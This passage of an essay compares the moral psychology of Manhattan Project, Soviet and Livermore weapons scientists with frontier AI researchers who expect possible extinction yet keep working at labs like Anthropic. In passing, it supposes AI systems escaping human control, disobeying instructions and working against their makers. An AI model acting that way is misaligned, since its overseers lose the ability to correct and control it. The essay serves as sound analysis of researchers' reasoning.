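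The director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, said something similar at his 1954 security clearance hearing. When scientists see something "technically sweet", he said, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded (quoted in Word and Silence, *week of the bomb wednesday*, 2019).

Feynman's recollection is about attention and Oppenheimer's is about the order in which scientists ask questions, but neither describes a second self with its own conscience. Six-day weeks and late nights also leave little time for reflection, whatever a person's psychology. Wilson said that before the test it was very hard to stop and think.

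Lifton's idea of numbing fits better with what happened next. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's transcript of the film's second part, Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists, recalls that the first reaction to Hiroshima was fulfillment, followed by shock. The physicist Otto Frisch felt nauseated as friends rushed to book tables for a celebration. On the evening of another celebration, Oppenheimer came across a younger scientist, sober, vomiting in the bushes. Feynman later sat in a New York restaurant working out how much of the city a Hiroshima-sized bomb would destroy, and thought people building bridges were crazy.

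The work seems to have held back feelings that returned once it was finished. But the scientists had also learned something new, because the bomb had been used in August 1945 and they had read that it killed about a hundred thousand people. Feynman's wife had died shortly before the test, so his gloom may have had more than one cause.

Bernard Feld, a graduate student at Los Alamos, had few reservations about Hiroshima but profound ones about Nagasaki. In an interview published by History Matters, he recalls that strategic bombing had accustomed people to killing on a large scale. This habituation resembles Vaughan's normalization of deviance, although it happened across whole countries rather than within one organization.

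### Wilson's meeting

Wilson's description of himself as an automaton is hard to reconcile with the meeting he organized a few months before Germany surrendered. He put up notices giving its subject as the "Impact of the Gadget", the gadget being the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that the meeting would get him into trouble with military intelligence, but Wilson held it anyway and Oppenheimer attended.

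In *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, a 1982 interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Wilson remembers a meeting of about 20 people, though in the documentary he says 30 to 50. They discussed why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer pointed out that diplomats would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations. If the bomb was still secret then, the diplomats would plan the postwar peace without knowing about the most important new weapon. The scientists also suspected that the military would try to keep it secret after the war. They agreed that they should build the bomb and demonstrate it.

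In hindsight, Wilson introduces this conclusion with the words "We came to the rationalization". But the argument had some merit, because atomic weapons did shape the postwar world, and a treaty written without knowledge of them might have been worse.

However, delegates signed the United Nations Charter on June 26, 1945, almost three weeks before the test, and Wilson doesn't mention anyone proposing to reconsider after that deadline passed. A defender could say that the test still came in time because the Charter took effect only in October. Either way, the meeting shows that people at Los Alamos discussed the danger at work, though they went back to the laboratory and worked harder afterward.

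### What the need-to-know rules did

Groves's security policy limited people to the information they needed for their own tasks. Los Alamos was a partial exception because its scientists insisted on talking freely among themselves. Wilson also traveled to Chicago about once a month as a courier and passed on colleagues' discussions about demonstrating the bomb along with technical news.

At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where a plant separated the explosive form of uranium, the rules were stricter. Feynman says that senior staff knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that the people under them had no idea what they were working on. When the physicist Emilio Segrè visited, he saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution. They told him they would handle the purified material the same way, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

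The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and had concluded that the Oak Ridge plant would never hold enough to be dangerous. But water slows neutrons down, which makes them much more effective at splitting atoms, so uranium in solution can start a lethal reaction with far less material. Feynman went there to explain the safety rules. An officer told him to give the instructions without the physics. Feynman refused, saying that nobody could follow the rules without understanding them, and after a few minutes' thought a colonel let him explain the physics. The engineers then redesigned the plant.

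The Oak Ridge workers couldn't worry about the reaction because they had never heard of it, not because they had pushed an unwelcome fact out of their minds. Once they understood it, they fixed the problem. An organization's secrecy can therefore hide a danger from its workers very effectively, and telling them about it can be all that is needed.

Another of Feynman's stories suggests, less comfortably, that telling people they are working on a weapon can make them work harder. The Army had assigned young technicians to run calculating machines at Los Alamos without telling them what the numbers meant. Feynman's group had finished three problems in nine months when Oppenheimer got permission for him to explain the project. The technicians were thrilled to learn that they were helping to fight the war. They worked nights, invented better methods and finished nine problems in the next three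 months, about nine times the earlier rate.

Learning what their work was for made the technicians more enthusiastic. If only secrecy had kept them at a job they would otherwise have found objectionable, at least some of them should have hesitated. Feynman told both stories for laughs thirty years later, and the technicians were encouraged by a war that most people thought was just. Still, knowing the purpose of their work can motivate people as easily as it can deter them.

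### The scientists who objected

Some Manhattan Project scientists tried to influence how the government used the bomb. At the project's laboratory in Chicago, a committee under the physicist James Franck wrote a report in June 1945 that urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to the world before using it on Japan. The chemist Glenn Seaborg, a member of the committee, recalls in an interview with the Academy of Achievement that it had seven or eight people. In July the physicist Leo Szilard gathered 70 signatures in Chicago for a petition to President Truman. The petition argued that the United States should not use atomic bombs on Japan unless it had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

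Four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, advised the government in June that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. Szilard's petition did not change the decision.

These documents count against any claim that weapons work necessarily numbs people. The signatories had helped to make the bomb and could still think clearly about what it would do to cities and to relations with the Soviet Union. They had more time than the scientists at Los Alamos, because Chicago had finished most of its share of the work by 1945. That fits Feynman's view that hard work keeps people from thinking.

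But the Chicago scientists objected to how the government might use the bomb, and the petition did not ask anyone to stop building it. Seaborg later defended the decision to develop it, saying that young critics had not lived through the fear of losing a race with Hitler. Full awareness of a danger evidently doesn't settle whether people should continue the work that creates it.

### Alibek and the Soviet biological weapons program

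The Soviet Union practiced compartmentalization on a much larger scale. Ken Alibek, a physician, became deputy head of Biopreparat, an organization that developed biological weapons while posing as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, so even the program's existence was secret.

In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek says he believed that the United States had a secret program of the same kind. In December 1991 he visited American facilities with a Soviet delegation and found no sign of one. He resigned soon afterwards and emigrated to the United States in 1992.

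Alibek, like Rotblat, justified his work by an enemy's program and left after learning that the program did not exist. Secrecy had helped keep both men believing in an outdated reason. Alibek's account is weaker evidence than Rotblat's, because the Soviet Union collapsed in the same month as his visit, which gave him other reasons to leave. He also wrote for American readers, who would be more sympathetic to someone who had been deceived. The physicists who kept working after Germany's surrender show that losing the original reason is often not enough to make people stop.

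### Gusterson at Livermore

The Manhattan Project lasted only a few years, during a war. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California has designed nuclear weapons since 1952, and its scientists had whole careers to think about what they were doing. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist and former antinuclear activist, went to live among them in 1987 for fieldwork that led to his book *Nuclear Rites* (1996). The fieldwork took two and a half years, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997).

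Gusterson did not find the weapons scientists hiding from their consciences. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that they did not fear the weapons they made, that three-quarters of them were active Christians, and that a surprising number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. They believed in deterrence, the idea that nuclear weapons prevent war by making retaliation certain. They had certainly heard the moral objections, because local churches criticized the laboratory during the 1980s, and some Christian scientists suffered greatly as a result.

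Gusterson argues that the laboratory produced this confidence. Many recruits came for well-funded research without the grant applications and tenure contests of a university. They then underwent a long security investigation, which *Nuclear Rites* describes as a rite of passage (Yee, 1998). Secrecy kept them from discussing their work with their families, and colleagues became the people who understood it. Nuclear tests served as a further initiation. In a passage quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, Gusterson writes that the laboratory shapes its scientists' fears and joys as well as their beliefs.

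In a conversation published by Guernica, Gusterson says that most of the scientists were quite sure nobody would ever use the weapons, and that Lifton regards this certainty as a form of denial. Certainty seems too strong, since a deterrent works only if its owner might use it. But the scientists could point out that no country had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Their prediction had held for more than forty years, although luck may have helped.

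The Los Alamos Study Group also quotes Gusterson's account of two critics who saw less conviction at the laboratories. Donald King, an administrator who quit the laboratory and joined the antinuclear movement, believed most employees had taken the job for the pay and never thought much about its morality. Debra Rosenthal said that scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia, another weapons laboratory, never discussed the ethics of their own work. An essay published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation argues that the great majority of scientists at such laboratories came for rapid advancement and unlimited opportunity, not national security.

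These descriptions are compatible with Gusterson's. People can take a job for the money and then sincerely adopt their colleagues' view of it. They may also stop discussing that view because everyone around them agrees.

Gusterson's own experience suggests that suppressed guilt isn't necessary for such a change. For years he had feared dying in a nuclear war, but the fear began to soften when he debated a Livermore scientist who sincerely thought the work honorable. Cohn (1987) spent time among the civilian strategists who plan for nuclear war, and she too became less frightened as she learned to speak their technical language. Neither had designed a weapon, so they had nothing to excuse, and time among calm experts was apparently enough to change how they felt.

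This makes socialization the better explanation for most of the Livermore scientists. Numbing remains plausible for people, including some at Los Alamos, who knew the danger, worked feverishly and were horrified soon afterwards. The evidence for full doubling is weak, because the memoirs describe distraction and postponement but hardly any sign of a second conscience. Structural secrecy instead explains how an organization can take a risk that few of its members would have accepted had they known all the facts.

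Gusterson's findings would look much the same if the scientists were sincere but wrong about deterrence. The findings also do not show that the scientists would have changed their minds if the case for deterrence had collapsed. Edward Teller, the physicist who pressed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, first feared the Nazis. He later told the Academy of Achievement that the Los Alamos scientists had in fact made sure that the United States got the bomb before the Soviet Union, and he may have believed each reason when he gave it.

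### How frontier labs differ

Frontier labs resemble weapons laboratories in some ways. The work is technically fascinating, the staff are young, and many of them fear that a rival will get there first. The differences matter more for compartmentalization:

| | Los Alamos, 1943–45 | Livermore, 1980s | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | A wartime government project | A laboratory funded by the government | Private companies |
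| Enemy at the start | Germany | The Soviet Union | None |
| How staff regard the danger | They know the bomb will kill, but have little time to discuss it | Most are sure that nobody will use the weapons | Some publicly give a 10% or higher chance of extinction |
| Leaving | Rotblat needed permission and had to conceal his reason | Staff can resign, but may be unable to show employers what they did | Staff can resign and explain why in public |

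Open talk of extinction is the hardest fact to reconcile with compartmentalization. Rosenthal's scientists never discussed the ethics of their work, but Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks discuss on social media the possibility that everyone will die. If they keep the danger apart from their work, they don't do it by staying silent. Researchers could still be numb to the danger, because a person can repeat a number without feeling anything, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect many builders do. They may also postpone the question of stopping until models become more capable, much as the curious physicists put it off until after the test.

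Gusterson's explanation also needs some adjustment for AI researchers. Livermore scientists could be calm because they thought the catastrophe would not happen, but a researcher who puts the risk at 10% can't be calm for that reason. A frontier lab could still teach its staff to believe something else just as sincerely, such as that the world is safer with their company in the lead. Shaya Zarkesh's letter describes that belief at Anthropic.

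AI also differs from the bomb in how it could cause a disaster. The bomb could not destroy a city until a government decided to use it, so its makers could tell themselves that someone else would make the decisive choice. In the scenarios that worry AI researchers most, by contrast, a system escapes human control without anyone choosing that result, so the people who train it cannot count on a later decision-maker to hold back.

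Private companies also keep secrets, mainly to protect themselves from competitors and spies. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive projects, and that staff on one new model had to check whether colleagues belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. Employees can still read that AI could kill everyone, but such rules could keep them from learning that a model at their own company had produced a troubling test result or suddenly become more capable. Structural secrecy could have the same effect without any rule if a long safety report were reduced to one reassuring line before it reached executives.

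Companies have also tried to control what people say when they leave. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements never to criticize it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Jacob Coxon resigned publicly and gave his reasons, which more than a thousand lab employees have since been able to weigh. Rotblat's colleagues thought he was going home to look for his wife, so they could not consider his reasons for leaving.

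Finally, the physicists' reason for building the bomb could expire. Rotblat joined to prevent a German monopoly on the bomb, and when Germany gave up its bomb project, he could see that his reason no longer applied. AI researchers began without a wartime enemy, and the race that many of them now cite as a reason has no obvious end. They may never see an event like Germany's surrender that makes it clear to everyone that the reason is gone.

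## The reply that staying is a considered choice

Many researchers who fear AI but keep building it say they don't have the conflict that the explanations so far assume. They believe that someone will build superintelligence whatever they do, that the result depends partly on who builds it, and that they can do more good inside a frontier lab than outside one. If they think the risk of extinction is high, that is one of their reasons for taking the job.

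The public is harder to convince. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the obvious response to a company that predicts vastly more powerful AI is "Then why are you racing to build it?" The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (not the James Carlsmith of the spools-and-pegs experiment) gives one of the most detailed answers in his November 2025 essay on leaving the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic.

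### Carlsmith's reasons for going

Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he eventually led a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. At Anthropic, he was going to help write the description of the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. He published the essay between the two jobs and spoke only for himself.

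He thinks the technology has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part in it. He writes that everyone who chooses to work there "should face this fact directly". He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. Even the plan he finds most promising depends on luck, or on getting weaker AI systems to solve the problem quickly. People would struggle to check those systems' work, and some of the systems might be working against their makers. He says a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company try to build superintelligence.

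People who stay usually argue that someone else would build the technology anyway, that they can stop later, that the benefits are worth the risk, or that rivals would be worse. Carlsmith, however, thinks the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk, probably not even for a purely selfish person, who would do better to wait a few years for safer methods. He thinks only the prospect of others building superintelligence could justify trying to build it, and he warns that people who just want to be "part of the action" can misuse this argument.

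Carlsmith then asks whether Anthropic does more good than harm. A frontier lab can study the most capable models and publish what it finds, support regulation, and raise the alarm at the right moment. It also intensifies the race and brings dangerous systems closer. Carlsmith feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic than with it, though he notes that its staff would then be doing something else, perhaps something useful. He is wary of hopes that depend on the company doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business. He is also less sure than he would like to be that its overall effect is good.

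He thinks one person can do good work inside a harmful institution, so that question does not settle the matter for him. By default, someone who joins an organization strengthens whatever it is already doing, but a particular job can have the opposite effect. He names Hubinger among the people whose work at Anthropic he thinks is right.

Carlsmith also raises objections to his own job at Anthropic, though he decided to take it. One is that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions will not help much. Another is that Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, which could encourage groupthink and make others reluctant to criticize it.

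Carlsmith is equally open about his doubts over his own incentives. He thinks Anthropic may be an echo chamber and that people easily absorb the views around them. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagree, and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see Anthropic's stock lose its value. When a reader asked why he would accept stock, he replied that refusing it would remove a real conflict of interest, but that he could use the money for donations, his own projects and perhaps a family, and that he cares about both altruistic and non-altruistic things. He said he would accept it for now and keep thinking about it.

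He set some conditions for staying. He would count it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from the public writing he wanted to do. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely. If he came to think that joining was a mistake, he hoped to "simply admit that I messed up, and to leave". He also expects Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

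Carlsmith's essay makes it hard to argue that he has lowered his estimate of the danger or kept silent about it. Diffusion of responsibility also seems unlikely, since he treats the decision as his own to defend. But he is a philosopher who has written about AI risk for years, and probably few of Anthropic's engineers have examined their reasons at such length.

### When staying follows from the beliefs

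For some researchers, working at an AI company may not be dissonant, in Festinger's sense, with believing that AI may kill everyone. That belief does not imply that they should not work there if they think their work makes the disaster less likely.

In the earlier example of Festinger's ratio, a researcher gave the danger a weight of 9 and the reasons for staying a weight of 3, which made dissonance 0.75. If the researcher thinks that staying reduces the danger, the 9 becomes a reason for staying, and dissonance falls to 0 / (0 + 12), or zero. Suppose the researcher also suspects, with a weight of 4, that the company is speeding up the race. Dissonance is then 4 / (4 + 12), or 0.25, the same as after quitting in the earlier example. By this measure, believing that staying reduces the danger can relieve a worried researcher's dissonance as much as quitting would.

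So a person's belief about the effect of their own work matters most. Suppose a safety researcher can move the risk of extinction up or down by one in a million, equivalent to 8,000 of eight billion lives. If the researcher is 60% sure that the effect is downward, staying saves 1,600 lives on average (0.6 × 8,000 − 0.4 × 8,000). If the researcher is only 40% sure, staying leads to 1,600 more deaths on average. The researcher's estimate of the overall extinction risk can be 10% in both cases.

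This weakens a common argument in defense of lab staff, that anyone who announces a 10% chance of extinction must be facing the facts. Such a person isn't denying the danger, but if they wanted to feel better about the job, they could keep the 10% estimate and raise their answer to the other question from 40% to 60%. None of the large surveys has asked that question.

Hubinger's posts show that some staff openly acknowledge their doubts. In January 2023 he announced on AI safety forums, under the username evhub, that he was joining Anthropic because its strategy seemed reasonable, though he was "quite uncertain" about it. His *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) is a public version of a document he wrote for colleagues, several of whom commented on it. Anthropic's staff could therefore read about the danger internally well before Hubinger and Samuel Marks alarmed the public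 in September 2026.

In the thread *evhub's Shortform*, Hubinger asked readers what Anthropic should do differently. He wrote that they were free to say it should shut down, but that he had heard this before and would not find it useful. One reader doubted that his team, whose job is to look for the company's mistakes, would ever challenge the core beliefs behind its strategy. The reader may be right, but people who have weighed an objection and rejected it would also be tired of hearing it.

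### A convenient belief can be true

Psychologists can sometimes explain why a person came to believe something, but that explanation does not show that the belief is false. An employee may believe that Anthropic makes the world safer because their friends, salary and self-respect depend on that belief, and the belief may still be true.

In another part of the same thread, for example, Hubinger defended Anthropic's agreement to supply Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies through Palantir, a software company. He argued that anyone who fears an AI catastrophe has to work with the government, and that trying to keep it from using AI would fail. He disclosed that he worked for Anthropic and had shown the company the post first. One reader called his explanation "overly convenient", since it spared him any conflict with his employer. That convenience was a reason to check the argument,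 but a reader without his incentives, who described themselves as a frequent critic of Anthropic, checked it and mostly agreed.

How someone came to hold a belief does affect how much others should learn from the fact that they hold it. Suppose employees would call their company good for the world 95% of the time if it were, and 90% if it were not. A listener who started at 50% should move only to 95 / (95 + 90), or about 51%, after hearing an employee say so. Hubinger allows for this by reminding readers that the company employs him when he calls it "very good". A listener can still judge an employee's reasons as if they had come from a stranger.

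People are also bad at noticing their own bias. In the discussion under Carlsmith's essay, another Anthropic employee wrote that they had pushed internally for commercially costly measures and had never noticed the value of their stock influencing them. A reader replied that not noticing an influence is weak evidence that it is absent. The employee agreed this was a risk, and thought their colleagues, their secure high-status job and a reluctance to hurt people's feelings probably biased them more than money did.

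Critics also have friends and reputations that can influence their views. Someone who publicly quits a lab gains a new audience, and would find it awkward to decide a year later that the lab had been right. Carlsmith made a related point when he declined to promise that his views would never move toward those of his new colleagues. They might know things he didn't, and changing his mind for that reason would mean he had learned from them.

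He had published his fears about AI long before Anthropic hired him, so the job did not produce them. But his essay favorable to Anthropic appeared after he had accepted the offer. That timing does not show that the offer changed his mind, though the essay alone cannot rule it out.

### Who joins and who leaves

Employees may be calm about their work without having talked themselves out of any worries. People who would be troubled by the work may never apply, or may leave soon after they start, leaving the lab with staff who can do the job with a clear conscience.

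Suppose that 1,000 qualified researchers all put the risk of extinction at 10%, and that 300 of them think joining a lab would help while 700 think it would do harm. Half of the first group (150 people) and 5% of the second (35 people) join. At the lab, 150 of 185 people, or 81%, think their presence helps. If 20 of the doubters resign within a year, the share rises to 150 of 165, or 91%. The lab is then close to unanimous on a question that divides the field, though nobody has changed their mind.

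Anthropic's history fits this pattern fairly well. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most early employees came from the AI safety community because the company's founders had left OpenAI over safety. Anthropic therefore hired people who were already afraid, which would explain their high estimates, but who thought that building AI carefully was the right response. The selection has continued as employees leave. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters in November, on the day its shares began trading. If safety-minded staff heed Yoshua Bengio's call to leave the labs, those who remain will be even more united in thinking they should stay.

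Selection also has limits as an explanation. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff and others told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Many newcomers may never have been much afraid, so they would have no conflict to explain. Some people who are troubled by the work will stay because they need the money or a visa. Selection only sorts people by what they already believe, so it cannot account for someone whose thinking changes on the job. Shaya Zarkesh recognized only after leaving how much of their thinking had been motivated reasoning. Before that, Zarkesh would have looked to outsiders like an employee at ease with the work.

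Not everyone who joins deliberates as Carlsmith did. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes hesitating over a job offer in 2022, when he was burned out and leaning toward a short contract at OpenAI. He told one of Anthropic's founders that the government would do nothing about AI until far too late. The founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely and trusted him. "In retrospect, that was the moment I decided to join", Vendrov writes. He was reconstructing the conversation from memory, and he chose emotionally intense moments because he remembered them best. The founder's influence in Washington was relevant to whether the company could do good, but the evidence for it was his own word, given while he was trying to recruit Vendrov.

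### Whether worried people sped up the race

Critics say that safety-minded staff helped create the danger they joined to reduce. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

The critics' case begins at OpenAI, before Anthropic existed. In her book on OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes how Dario Amodei, who oversaw safety research there, came to help build its early language models. One of his teams was teaching AI systems to follow human preferences, and he wanted a model strong enough for people to have "a meaningful conversation about human values" with it. According to Hao, he later argued that OpenAI should enlarge its language model as fast as possible but hold back its release, to give the company a lead. Some colleagues preferred to go more gradually. For GPT-3,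 the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer at once. GPT-3 then led DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) to put more resources into language models. Amodei and several colleagues from this work later founded Anthropic.

Hao also concludes that no other company was ready to spend on that scale until ChatGPT succeeded. If so, "someone else would build it anyway" was a weaker argument in 2019 than it is now, and it became stronger partly because people acted on it. Those people could still have acted consistently with what they believed at each step. A defender of the argument can answer that Google had invented the underlying technology, that colleagues with no special interest in safety also pushed for larger models, and that nobody knows how long other companies would have waited.

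Readers of evhub's thread made a more recent version of the complaint. One wrote that Anthropic had made a little progress on safety while substantially accelerating the arms race. Another argued that people who say they must speed up a race to do safety research should be very sure of it. This reader put the chance that they are right below 50%, and thought Anthropic could stay slightly behind its rivals and still earn nearly as much.

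Amodei has replied to such criticism at length. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his answer to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed nine things Anthropic had done, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on automating AI research. Amodei calls these ordinary business and says much of the list follows from the company's "race to the top". He writes that he has repeatedly learned that raising the industry's standards is "hugely more effective" from the frontier. He admits some mistakes and names measures that cost the company money, such as support for a California safety law and strict filters against biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees that these measures were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

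Carlsmith's answer is more modest. He accepts that Anthropic adds to the AI race but thinks the good it can do probably outweighs this. He also thinks parts of the safety community used to worry too much that safety research would make AI more capable.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, turns the consistency argument against the people who rely on it. Soares, who signs himself So8res, does not claim to know whether it can be right to build superintelligence because others would do it less safely. But he argues that leaders who say they cannot stop the train have a duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances that leave them no choice. He complains that when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject, and that the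 closest he came to an answer was to say the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

To pass Soares's test, a person needs more than a reason to stay. Someone who believes that only competition justifies the work should also want to end the competition and be willing to say so. Carlsmith largely passes, since he supports a global halt to superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. When readers asked why he had not signed a public statement calling for a ban, he said he wanted to think through its requirement of strong public support and might still sign. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already signed it.

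### New reasons for the same work

The biggest problem for the considered-choice view is that the reasons have changed. When Hubinger joined in 2023, he mentioned as one safeguard that Anthropic did not publish advances in capabilities. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists commitments that the company later dropped from its safety policy, including one to plan for pauses. In February 2026 Anthropic softened the policy's central commitment and, according to Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026), acknowledged that unilateral pledges would not survive while rivals had no such constraints. Calvin's list includes a later company comment that "you can't do safety from second place". The company trained more capable models throughout this period, while its idea of being careful seemed to change from not pushing the frontier to leading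 it.

If a decision is based on a reason, losing that reason should sometimes reverse the decision. When someone replaces the old reasons with new ones and keeps the same decision, an observer may suspect that they decided first and found the reasons afterward.

Defenders of the view can fairly reply that a pledge may achieve nothing once rivals have refused to copy it, even if it made sense when they seemed likely to. Amodei defends the changes as necessary flexibility. A company's reasons can also change even if no individual's reasons do, since employees who cared most about the old commitment may have left, while others had never relied on it. Anthropic also recently delayed a training run, so its conduct is not completely fixed.

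This answer would be stronger if people had said in advance what would make them stop. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that if he ran an AI company, he would want no part in a model that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he were only unsure about the model, he would ask what a pause could accomplish. A pause might persuade governments and rivals to act, or they might laugh and carry on. The question is sensible, but it makes stopping depend on a forecast of how others will behave. The same kind of forecast led Anthropic to weaken its commitment in February.

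Anyone who had joined partly because of that commitment then had reason to reconsider. If staying is a considered choice, some of those people should have resigned or fought to restore the commitment, and the rest should be able to say what replaced it in their reasoning.

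## What AI researchers and developers say about their own conduct

A few researchers have interviewed developers at length about how they live with their work. They mostly spoke to people who build ordinary software, and asked about biased or faulty products but hardly ever about extinction. Staff of frontier labs have explained themselves mainly in resignation letters and to journalists, usually after leaving. Nobody gathered either kind of testimony to test the four explanations, so it can only support or weaken them indirectly.

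### Developers of ordinary AI systems

Between February and October 2022, one interviewer asked 40 people who design and maintain AI systems in various countries and industries general questions about a developer's duties and virtues. The interviewer found most of them on LinkedIn and ten through other participants.

The developers thought that they and most of their colleagues had good intentions. They accepted that some AI systems do harm, but blamed inexperience or ignorance. Seventeen said the occupation was neither ethical nor unethical, mainly because it was too new for anyone to have examined it. One said that "we're not wondering if what we're doing is ethical or not". The developers were also asked whether their occupation serves some higher good, as medicine serves health. The most common answer, from ten people, was that it depends on the industry. In their view, a developer would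 aim for health in a hospital, justice in a law firm, and perhaps just accuracy at a weapons manufacturer. People who think this way leave the moral question to their employer, a mild form of displacement of responsibility.

The interviewer then asked whether they could pause a project, or pull part of a working system, to investigate a possible harm, and whether developers in their position should be able to:

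| Answer | Can do it | Should be able to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, directly | 17 | 16 |
| Only by taking it to a manager | 13 | 18 |
| No | 7 | 1 |
| Interviewer did not ask | 3 | 5 |

Thirty of the 37 developers asked the first question said they could stop the work or go to someone who might. Seven knew of cases in which developers had halted a project for ethical reasons, and three said they would step in even without the authority. But about half of those who answered the second question thought developers should only raise the alarm and let someone else decide. They may have wanted to avoid the responsibility, or they may have had a good reason, since switching off a system that people rely on can also cause harm.

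The developers did not see some of their moral decisions as moral. One described being unable to maximize both a measure of safety and a measure of fairness, and settling on some amount of each. That is a judgment about whose interests matter more, but to the developer it felt like adjusting a setting. A person who makes such choices all day has no moral conflict to suppress, because they don't see the choices as moral.

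In another set of 40 interviews, researchers questioned American developers of predictive software for health care and looked for the moral disengagement that Bandura described. Seventy percent of the developers said something that showed moral engagement. In most of these statements they only recognized a moral issue, and in fewer they also accepted responsibility or identified something they could do. The researchers also found eight ways developers played down possible harms or deflected responsibility for them. Classifying such statements takes judgment, because a developer who says that a doctor will check the software's output may be making an excuse or may be describing how the hospital works.

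Awareness was therefore common among the medical developers, but fewer accepted responsibility. A researcher at a frontier lab who publicly gives a 10% chance of extinction is aware of the danger, but we can't tell from that estimate whether they feel responsible for it.

People who work full-time on ethics describe a more practical problem. Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and two colleagues interviewed 25 of them at technology companies for a paper published in 2023. These workers struggled to get attention from teams rushing to launch products. They had trouble quantifying ethics for managers who reward measurable results, and they lost useful contacts whenever the company reorganized. Raising a concern was personally risky, especially for workers from marginalized groups. Under these conditions, a company can ignore a danger even if nobody there has adopted a comforting belief about it.

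These findings are hard to apply to frontier labs. The interviews with the first 40 developers ended in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT made the dangers of advanced AI a common topic. Developers of hospital software can also test it and fix the faults they find, whereas a frontier researcher who worries about extinction has no such routine and may have to persuade an entire company, or several, to slow down.

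### Why Coxon left

Jacob Coxon studied mathematics and joined OpenAI in 2023, then moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later. New York Magazine interviewed him and seven other former lab employees. According to 不懂经, he recalled that the job at first felt much like other mathematical research. He knew the industry was important, but thought he could leave the philosophical questions and strategic choices to others.

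By the time he left, he was frightened by what the next model was expected to do. If that model turned out not to be dangerous, he thought, the one after it would be. Researchers still had to supply AI systems with ideas and spend much of their time looking after them, but he worried that a later generation might have ideas as good as theirs. A person would then only need to tell it to do good research and let it run.

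A conversation about Anthropic's plans for the following year settled the matter for Coxon. He had assumed that all of society would take AI seriously as superintelligence approached, but he learned that some of the people in the conversation no longer expected regulation to arrive in time and had even less hope of international cooperation.

Coxon's early attitude combines displacement of responsibility with the kind of absorption that Feynman remembered from Los Alamos. His account offers little evidence of self-justification, because his worry grew during three years of investment in the work and he does not describe having talked himself out of an earlier fear. He had apparently relied on somebody else to deal with the danger, and he resigned after learning that his colleagues did not expect anyone to.

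Coxon said that working at a lab is a way to cope with feeling powerless, a reason for staying that none of the four explanations quite covers. People who can watch the next model being trained feel involved in what is happening, and so perhaps a little safer. This would ease their fear without changing what they believe about the risk. In Festinger's formula, a more serious danger makes quitting a greater relief, but if Coxon is right, the most frightened people may be the most reluctant to leave.

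*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the thread in which Coxon announced his resignation and gave different reasons why OpenAI and Anthropic keep building. He writes that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. His description of OpenAI resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's suspicion that many builders do not quite believe what they say. His description of Anthropic is close to the considered choice that Joe Carlsmith defends, except that Coxon doubts the belief it rests on. He told Axios that it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead.

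In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to later. A witness who wanted only to damage the company would probably not have mentioned that he had seen no such compromise. But he had been there for just four months, and his remark about OpenAI is a judgment about how deeply other people feel something, which is hard to observe.

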